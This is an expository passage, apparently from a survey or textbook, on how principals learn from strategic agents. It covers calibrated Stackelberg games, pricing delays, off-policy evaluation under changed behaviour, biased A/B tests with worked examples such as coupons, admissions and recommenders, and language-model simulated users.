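The delay method assumes that agents know the principal's algorithm and see its current decision before they respond. Real agents often have to guess. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) assumes only that these guesses are calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. In the game, an agent's forecasts must match the principal's behaviour on average over the rounds in which those forecasts lead the agent to take the same action.

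Suppose a taxpayer reports her income honestly if she thinks the chance of an audit is at least 0.30, and cheats otherwise. In the rounds when she is honest, her forecasts average at least 0.30, so the tax office must be auditing at about that rate or more. It therefore can't trick her into staying honest with fewer audits. If it audits 35 percent of the time in every round, she can't cheat often, because she would have to keep forecasting less than 0.30 when the true rate is 0.35. The extra five percentage points protect the office against small errors in her forecasts.

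Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for finite games in general, under a mild condition, a principal that learns well gets exactly its Stackelberg value in the long run. This is the most it could get in a single round if it knew the agent's payoffs and the agent knew its strategy. The principal can't get more by creating misleading patterns. But the guarantee takes effect slowly. One part of the bound on the shortfall shrinks with roughly the fourteenth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many rounds.

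Agents who keep only their ordinary regret low are easier to exploit than agents who also keep their swap regret low. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) reviews proofs that a principal can manipulate some agents with low ordinary regret into giving it more than its Stackelberg value. Low swap regret prevents this, and Haghtalab and colleagues show that calibrated agents have low swap regret.

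Calibrated agents make their best choice for the current round, so they don't try to mislead the principal. The result shows that a principal can learn from agents who know little about its strategy, but not that it can learn from agents who lie.

### When the agent knows more than the learner

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated games in which both players plan for the long run and neither discounts the future. Each player chooses a learning algorithm, and the choices form an equilibrium if neither player can raise their long-run average payoff by switching algorithms. If one player knows all the payoffs, there is always an equilibrium in which she gets her Stackelberg value. But in some games, no equilibrium gives the other player his Stackelberg value, however many rounds they play and even if he starts out almost fully informed.

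The proof uses two possible games that give the less informed player the same payoffs, so he can't tell them apart from his own results. He would like to commit to a different strategy in each. The informed player prefers what he would do in the first game, so she acts as if that game were the real one. An advertiser does much the same when her slots are worth 0.70 but she acts as if they were worth 0.25.

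The less informed player sometimes finds out which game he is in but can't profit from it. For example, if a seller would raise its price as soon as it recognized a high-value buyer, she would hide how much she is willing to pay. The seller can avoid this problem by using information from outside the game that the buyer can't influence, such as market research. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the less informed player can get his Stackelberg value if he receives outside signals that become more accurate over time.

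When neither player knows everything at the start, being better informed may not be an advantage. In one example with two possible games, the less informed player can tell from his own payoff after a single round which game they are playing. The other player's payoffs are the same in both games, so she learns nothing from them.

Some learning problems are impossible even with honest agents. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026), the agent's type changes at random each round, and the principal doesn't know each possible type's payoffs. The agent always gives her true best response, but if the principal sees only her actions, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero. If the principal also learns her type after each round, regret of order √T over T rounds is possible.

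### Patience, groups and the cost of waiting

Delays work only if agents are impatient. Amin and colleagues prove that, whatever algorithm a seller uses, its strategic regret against some buyer is at least T_γ/12. For a buyer who doesn't discount, T_γ equals T, so the seller loses at least a twelfth of a unit per round on average, however many rounds there are. Such a buyer compares the whole series of prices that each way of behaving would bring her and chooses the best, as if making a single purchase. If the seller posted random prices that didn't depend on her answers, it could learn her true demand, because she would have no reason to lie unless she expected it to use those answers later.

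Whether a seller gains by changing its price as it learns depends on how patient the buyer is compared with the seller. If both discount the future equally, the seller gains nothing, according to *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018). For a buyer who is much less patient, *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes a simple two-phase method that starts with random prices. Few of those prices are close enough to the buyer's value that she would lose little money by lying.

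Assuming a limit on how much an agent manipulates may be more realistic than assuming she is impatient. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, give the agent a budget for the total squared distance between her actions and those of a myopic agent. In their model, the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds is of order log T or the budget, whichever is larger, up to a maximum of order T. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14. Ignoring constants, a budget of 10 would make little difference, but a budget of 10,000 would raise regret to about 10,000. They also give an example in which a little manipulation helps the principal because it happens to reduce the bias in the principal's estimates.

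The more often an advertiser buys, the longer the seller must wait before letting its bids affect later prices. Suppose an advertiser buys 1,000 slots a day and discounts the future by a tenth each day. A lie about one slot could affect the price of 1,000 slots on every later day, so the seller would have to wait about 116 days to reduce the possible gain to 0.05. The same is true of 1,000 advertisers who each buy one slot a day and agree to share the gains from lying. A group may also be more patient than its members, since a trade association can outlast any one advertiser's campaign. Research on learning from several agents at once often leaves out these incentives to lie for later gain. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), for example, assumes that every agent is myopic.

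Many platforms can't wait 116 days. A spam filter that ignored the last four months of spam would miss most new tricks, and an advertiser's value for a slot may change within a week. The bound covers the worst case, in which one response changes everything that follows. A platform that learns from many people could respond sooner if it limited each person's influence. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* suggests doing this with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single response has much effect on the result. The paper leaves open whether this works better than a delay. Differential privacy would offer less protection against a large group that coordinates its lies.

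## Evaluating a new policy on data shaped by the old one

A principal usually wants to know how well a new policy will do before deploying it. Testing the policy takes time, and in lending or medicine a bad trial can do harm. Many principals therefore estimate the result from their existing logs. The standard methods for doing this assume that people will keep behaving as they did under the old policy.

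### Reweighting the log

In the training-course example, the employment office advised a random half of people to enrol, and the job rate was 47 percent among them and 43 percent among the others. The office now wants to estimate the job rate if it advised 90 percent of people to enrol. The advised group would be 1.8 times as large and the other group a fifth as large, so the office weights their results by 1.8 and 0.2 respectively. The estimated job rate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 47 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 43 = 46.6 percent.

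Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. For a new policy π and a log collected under an old policy π₀, the estimate is

V(π) = average of w · y, where w = π(z | x) / π₀(z | x)

The weight corrects for only one of the four factors that produce the log, the principal's choice of z. The other three cancel from the ratio only if they are the same under both policies. People must show the same features x under π as under π₀, because the average is taken over the features they showed under π₀. Compliance must also be the same, because each y reflects what a person did after hearing z. Finally, the outcome that follows an action must be the same for people with given features. It can change if a different mix of types comes to show those features.

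Compliance could easily change under the new policy, because advice that goes to nearly everyone contains less information. If half of the compliers started ignoring the recommendation to enrol, the job rate would be 44.8 percent, but the estimate from the log would still be 46.6 percent.

Even when nobody changes their behaviour, reweighting the log works only if the old policy made each recommendation often enough, a requirement known as overlap. If it gave some people a recommendation only once in a thousand times, a few rows of the log will have very large weights, and if it never gave them that recommendation, there are no rows to reweight.

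A doubly robust estimator adds a model m(x, z) that predicts the outcome for someone with features x after recommendation z:

V(π) = average of [ Σ_z′ π(z′ | x) · m(x, z′) + w · (y − m(x, z)) ]

The sum is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the last term corrects it with the weighted errors that the model makes on the log. Suppose the office's model predicts 40 percent for everybody, which is 7 points too low for people who got the recommendation and 3 points too low for the rest. The weighted errors average 6.6 points, and adding them brings the estimate back to 46.6 percent. If the model is right, its errors average zero, and mistakes in the weights do not bias the estimate.

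The doubly robust estimate is therefore accurate if either the model or the weights are. But neither accounts for how people would respond to π. The model was fitted to data from people who were complying with the old policy, and both parts average over the features those people showed. In the example with fewer compliers, the doubly robust estimate is also 46.6 percent.

Both formulas estimate the recommendation value of a policy. To estimate its treatment value, the principal would have to weight by the action taken, and private types would then bias the estimate unless the principal had an instrumental variable.

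### A log that ranks two thresholds in the wrong order

Features cause the larger error in the score example, where people can raise their scores by up to 0.20 without becoming qualified. Suppose the principal used a threshold of 0.60 and later learned who was qualified, even among the people it rejected. No outcome is missing, so the principal doesn't need weights.

On this log, a threshold of 0.80 appears to reject the 20 qualified people in every 100 who score between 0.60 and 0.80, so its predicted accuracy is 80 percent, no better than the current rule's. When the principal deploys it, those 20 people raise their scores to 0.80, unqualified people stop raising theirs, and accuracy is 100 percent. In an evaluation on the log, 0.80 ranks below 0.61, the retraining learner's first step, although 0.61 achieves only 81 percent accuracy in use.

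A larger log would not change the results, because the principal would still not know each person's original score. Someone at 0.60 may have started at 0.41 or at 0.59, so two people who look the same now could respond quite differently to the next rule.

### Feedback that reveals where people started

Vo and colleagues change the order of events so that the learner sees people's original features. In their lending example, the bank doesn't publish its rule. A customer applies with the features she has, and the bank approves her with a probability that depends on them. If the bank refuses her, it gives her at least two personal recommendations, such as paying off some debt, and tells her the chance of approval if she follows each one. She can then change her features and reapply. The log therefore contains her features both before and after she responded.

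Her choice also provides evidence about how much she minds the effort. She is assumed to pick, from the recommendations and her original features x⁰, the option x that maximizes

π(x) − α · d(x, x⁰)

where d is a basic cost of the change that is the same for everyone and known to the bank, and α is her own sensitivity to cost.

Suppose a refused customer would have a 30 percent chance of approval if she reapplied unchanged. Paying off a little debt (d = 1) would raise it to 50 percent, and paying off a lot (d = 3) would raise it to 80 percent. She will pay off a lot if α is below 0.15, a little if α is between 0.15 and 0.20, and nothing if α is above 0.20. Her choice narrows α to a range. The bank can use many such choices to estimate how α varies among people with the same starting features.

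It can then predict responses to a policy it has never used. If the new policy offered 40 percent for the small repayment and 90 percent for the large one, everyone with α below 0.20 would make the large repayment and nobody would make the small one. An analyst with only the final features could not know that the people who used to make small repayments would switch to large ones.

The estimator has the same two parts as before, but it uses each person's full sequence of original features x⁰, first decision t⁰, final features x and final decision t.

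V(π) = Σ m(x, t) · p_π(x⁰, t⁰, x, t) + average of [ W · (y − m(x, t)) ]

W = p_π(t⁰, x, t | x⁰) / p_π₀(t⁰, x, t | x⁰)

The sum covers all possible paths. Suppose the estimated costs imply that 20% of people with some starting point would take a certain path under the old policy and 40% would take it under the new one. Each logged result on that path then counts twice.

As the log grows, the estimate approaches the true value if either the outcome model is right or there is enough overlap between paths. Either way, the bank also needs the right model of how people respond, because the "doubly robust" property doesn't protect against errors in that model. The response model is fairly restrictive. It assumes that the logarithm of α is normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the starting features and a spread that is the same for everyone. People consider only the changes the bank recommends,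 and those changes must differ in basic cost so that ties almost never occur. The model also assumes that the set of possible features is finite and that nothing hidden affects both the features people choose and the outcome.

In practice, first applications must also show what people are like before they respond to the rule. If refused customers pass the bank's advice on to their friends, the friends may change their features before they first apply, and the bank again can't observe their original features.

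In tests from 2026, Vo and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 11,000 applicants, with 30 runs at each size, and the estimates approached the true value as the number of applicants grew. When they gave the estimator the wrong cost parameters, such as a spread of 0.7 instead of the true 1.0, adding applicants didn't remove the error. They also included 1,000 people who might choose features at random if no recommendation suited them. The resulting bias shrank as other applicants joined, but the number of such people was fixed. If such people made up a constant share of applicants, we should expect some bias to remain.

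A second test started from 1,000 German credit records with 18 features, eight of which people could change. The researchers generated 200,000 more records like them and ran the estimator on samples of 9,500 to 190,000, with similar results. In both tests, the researchers' own model generated the applicants' responses and the bank's profits. The tests therefore confirm that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether real borrowers respond as the model assumes.

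### Why an A/B test can pick the wrong targeting rule

If the log can't predict how people will respond to a new policy, an ordinary A/B test may not either. In such a test, a principal treats a random half of people and compares results. To decide whom to treat in future, it estimates the effect separately for people with different features and treats those for whom the effect is positive. *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2022) shows that this can fail because nobody has a reason to change her features to get the treatment while it is assigned at random.

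In Munro's main example, a shop gives out coupons. Half of its customers would buy anyway, and each earns the shop $10 without a coupon or $5 with one. The other half are reluctant and never buy without a coupon. With one, they buy 75 percent of the time, for an average profit of $3.75. The shop can't see which customers are reluctant, but reluctant customers leave the product in their online cart for a while, and the others normally pay at once.

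In an A/B test, a coupon would add $3.75 for customers who wait and lose $5 for those who don't. The shop would conclude that it should send a coupon to everyone who waits. Once it does, half of the regular buyers will start waiting too, because regular buyers' costs of waiting are spread evenly between $0 and $10 and the $5 discount is now guaranteed.

| Chance of a coupon for those who wait | Regular buyers who wait | Profit per customer predicted from the A/B test | Actual profit per customer |
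|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | $6.88 | $5.63 |
| 75% | 37.5% | $6.41 | $5.70 |
| 50% | 25% | $5.94 | $5.63 |

The best rule gives a coupon to a random three quarters of the customers who wait. This loses a few sales but makes waiting less attractive to regular buyers. Repeating the test after the change wouldn't reveal this. When everyone who waits gets a coupon, it still adds $0.83 on average for those customers, so the rule appears to be treating the right group.

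Whether to randomize depends on who responds. In Munro's example, a software firm offers an upgrade to people who complete a course, and the offer leads more of the customers who would benefit to take the course. Their response helps the firm, and offering the upgrade to everyone who completes the course remains the best rule.

Munro instead experiments on the rule itself. The principal announces a rule, lets a batch of people respond, records the average result, and then tries another rule. After each batch, the principal updates its estimate of how every possible rule would perform and how uncertain that estimate is. It next tries the rule with the highest optimistic estimate, which leads it to explore rules it knows little about. This method, a form of Bayesian optimization, assumes that similar rules give similar results but needs no model of why people respond. Under standard assumptions,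 regret grows like the square root of the number of batches times a power of the logarithm of that number, and the power rises with the number of distinct feature values. However, a batch of thousands of customers provides only one observation of a rule, and people need time to learn about each new rule.

In an online experiment reported in 2022, Munro asked two waves of 316 people how much they liked mathematics and gave them an optional algebra question. The first wave got no reward, while the second got a $1 bonus for a correct answer. The share who answered correctly rose from 29 to 48 percent among people who didn't like mathematics, and from 56 to 71 percent among those who did. A correct answer therefore became weaker evidence of liking the subject. Munro fitted a model to these responses and used it to simulate the sequential experiment with 2,000 people per batch. Average regret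 fell quickly in the simulation. Later work has considered two limits of the approach. Vo and colleagues object that repeated trials are often too costly or ethically unacceptable when the stakes are high. The method also assumes that each person's result doesn't depend on how others respond.

### When there are only so many places

Applicants' outcomes are not independent when places are limited. Suppose a college has 300 places for 1,000 applicants and tells ten of them, chosen at random, that essays will count for more this year. They work on their essays, and their chance of admission rises from 30 to 50 percent. On average, the ten gain two places that would have gone to other applicants. If the college had told everybody, the average chance would still have been 30 percent.

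In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager (2022) model a college that scores applicants by a weighted sum of test scores and grades and admits a fixed share of them. Applicants know the weights and last year's admission threshold, and decide how much to improve. Their efforts determine this year's threshold, which may rise and fall for several years before it settles. If applicants control their results exactly, the threshold may never settle, because when it rises slightly too far, many people give up at once and it falls again. If luck affects exam results enough, people respond more gradually, and Sahoo and Wager prove that each set of weights leads to one stable threshold.

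The college wants the weights that work best once the threshold has settled. Changing them has two effects:

total effect = direct effect of the weights + effect of the threshold × change in the threshold

An ordinary experiment with a few applicants measures only the direct effect. Sahoo and Wager's design also measures the indirect effect that comes through a change in the threshold. The college tells each applicant that it will score her with weights randomly set very slightly above or below the standard ones, and that it will randomly raise or lower her score by a few points. These changes average out to zero across applicants, so they don't disturb the overall threshold. The college then uses regressions to estimate how each change affects outcomes and the number of people who get over the threshold.

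Suppose a slightly higher weight on grades lifts an extra 2 percent of applicants over the threshold, and raising the threshold by one point keeps out 4 percent once applicants have responded to it. If the college raised the weight for everyone, it would have to raise the threshold by half a point to keep the number of places the same. The college can include this increase in its estimate of the total effect, adjust the weights a little in the direction that helps, and repeat.

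The researchers tested this in a simulation based on 14,915 American students who were in eighth grade in 1988. The simulated college admitted 30 percent of applicants. They assumed that everyone could raise test scores easily and that richer students could raise grades more easily than poorer ones. The table gives the average result per applicant for two possible aims, counting rejected applicants as zero.

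| How the college chose its weights | Months of later study | Admitting poorer students (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring responses | 4.02 | 1.63 |
| Allowing for responses but not competition | 5.10 | 1.71 |
| Allowing for both | 5.95 | 2.71 |

For a third aim, admitting students with strong underlying test results, the methods scored 2.68, 2.65 and 2.77, so accounting for competition mattered much less. Who benefited also depended on the aim. Richer students could raise their grades more easily and tended to study for longer, so the best weights for maximizing months of study rewarded grades. The best weights for admitting poorer students counted good grades against an applicant. The simulation used a million applicants per step and only eight types of student, so a real college with a few thousand applicants a year would learn far more slowly. The college would also have to explain why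 it gave identical applicants very slightly different scores.

### Recommenders that learn from each other's data

An A/B test of two recommenders can mislead even when the platform has plenty of items to recommend. The platform usually shows each recommender to a random half of users but trains both on everyone's clicks, so each benefits from data it would not have had by itself. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

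Suppose people watch 10 minutes a day with the old recommender. A new one shows more unfamiliar videos, which reduces viewing by a minute, but what it learns adds 3 minutes if all of the data come from it. If everybody used the new recommender, they would watch 12 minutes. In a test where both recommenders learn from the same log, only half of the data come from the new one, so both groups gain 1.5 minutes. People watch 11.5 minutes with the old recommender and 10.5 with the new one, so the platform wrongly keeps the old one.

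Brennan and colleagues compare three other designs. A cluster-randomized test assigns each group of similar users, such as a country, to one recommender. A data-diverted test randomizes individual users but trains each recommender only on its own users' data. A user-corpus co-diverted test also splits the items, so each half of the users sees only half of the catalogue. The table applies their model to the example, assuming that a fifth of what a recommender learns about a user comes from other clusters, and that losing half the catalogue lowers the old recommender's result by 0.6 minutes and the new one's by 0.8.

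| Design | Old recommender | New recommender | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment of each (the truth) | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Shared log | 11.5 | 10.5 | −1.0 |
| Clusters | 10.3 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| Separate data | 10.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate data and items | 9.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 |

All three designs get the direction right here but underestimate the gain. Randomizing by cluster helps only to the extent that users learn little from outside their own cluster, and having fewer units to randomize makes the estimate less precise. Separate data give each recommender less to learn from, which reduces the performance of the more data-dependent one more. This problem is worst when the groups differ in size, though a platform can compare two equal groups and leave everyone else out of the analysis. Splitting the catalogue adds a similar problem with items. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) point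 out in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that separate data are also expensive, because the platform may have to train and store two versions of every model for each of its many tests.

How the designs rank depends on the numbers of users and items. In 2023 simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that all three designs reduced the bias, with splitting users and items reducing it most and clustering least. With a shared log, the worst estimates of how often users took up a recommender's suggestions were nearly ten times the true rate.

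Their field evidence comes from a large recommender system that promoted recently published content in some randomly chosen countries. The recommender hadn't changed in the other countries, yet people there also watched more of the recent content if their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries, presumably because the system had learned from the shared data which new items were good. In the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. The researchers acknowledge that comparing countries before and during the test is not rigorous evidence. Countries with similar tastes might have moved in the same direction anyway.

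### When the test still picks the winner

A platform may not care about the exact size of the gain as long as it chooses the better recommender. Li and colleagues study when a platform can make that choice correctly from a test with a shared log. They model the recommenders as two bandit algorithms that each serve one user per round and learn from both results.

Whether the test ranks the two algorithms correctly depends on why the worse one is worse. If it explores too much, its unnecessary trials lower its performance in the test just as they would if it ran alone, and the test correctly ranks it second. If it explores too little, it benefits from the other algorithm's trials, which provide the data it should have collected itself, and the test wrongly ranks it first.

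The greedy algorithm in the example with one failed trial is likely to abandon the better option when it runs alone, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. When it shares data with an algorithm that keeps trying both options, it soon identifies the better one, and Li and colleagues prove that its regret then stays below a constant however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm's regret still grows at least like log T, because it keeps trying the worse option to produce data that both algorithms use. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm by a margin of order log T, although the exploring algorithm is better by a margin of order T when each runs on its own data.

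They suggest a check that uses the gradual rollout most platforms already do, in which a new algorithm goes to a growing share of users. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more users, it is probably the wrong choice. In the two-recommender example, users with the old recommender watch a minute more than users with the new one at every split. But average viewing across all users is 11 minutes when half of them have the old recommender and 10.2 when nine tenths do. The check requires other conditions to stay the same during the rollout, which may be hard to ensure over several weeks.

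### Simulated users

Some researchers hope to avoid live tests by running recommenders on simulated users built from language models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, built a mock film website for this purpose. Each simulated user has a profile drawn from a real person's ratings, a memory of what it has seen, and a fatigue score that rises with every action until it leaves. The user looks at posters and descriptions and can click, turn the page, watch, rate or exit.

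They tried five recommenders, from random suggestions to a modern neural network called DeepFM. With GPT-4o as the language model, simulated users clicked on 23 percent of random suggestions and 45 percent of DeepFM's. Ranked by click rate, the five recommenders came out in the same order as on a standard offline measure, which is based on how many of the films a real person later rated appear in a recommender's top 20 suggestions. The click rates themselves are less reliable, since DeepFM's ranged from 29 to 54 percent depending on the language model.

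The paper's "Real-World" offline measure comes from the later part of an old log, not from a live A/B test. Agreement with it shows that the simulated users have roughly the right tastes, but they still may not predict how people would respond to a new recommender, which is what an A/B test would measure.

*AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on records of real sessions instead of only giving it a description of a person. The model learns to predict the page that follows each action. It also compares what the person did with alternatives and explains why the person's choice suited her better. The simulated users correctly sorted 82 percent of films into those the real person had interacted with and those she had not, when each group made up half of the films shown. Their predicted ratings were typically off by about half a star. Another language model,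 GPT-4o, rated their behaviour around 4.5 out of 5 for resembling a human's, but human judges might not agree.

These checks cover tastes, ratings and overall session patterns, but not whether simulated users change their behaviour when the recommender changes what it learns from clicks. Zhang and colleagues' simulated users ignore a recommendation when a film doesn't appeal to them or they are tired. But the researchers set the activity and fatigue levels themselves, and matching those settings doesn't show that simulated users ignore recommendations as often as real people do, or for the same reasons.

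A user model trained on real sessions could reproduce old strategic behaviour under a new policy that gives users no reason for it. If trained on the horror fan's log, the model would still skip comedies under a recommender that ignored clicks, and the simulation would repeat the error in the old log.

The music experiment by Cen and colleagues offers a better test. Researchers could give simulated users the same random songs as the human participants, along with the same two descriptions of what the algorithm learns from, and count how many songs they rate. The simulation would have to match the size of the difference between the two groups as well as its direction, since language models can easily guess what such an experiment is about. It would also have to reproduce the smaller effect that expecting recommendations had on people who rarely use such services.
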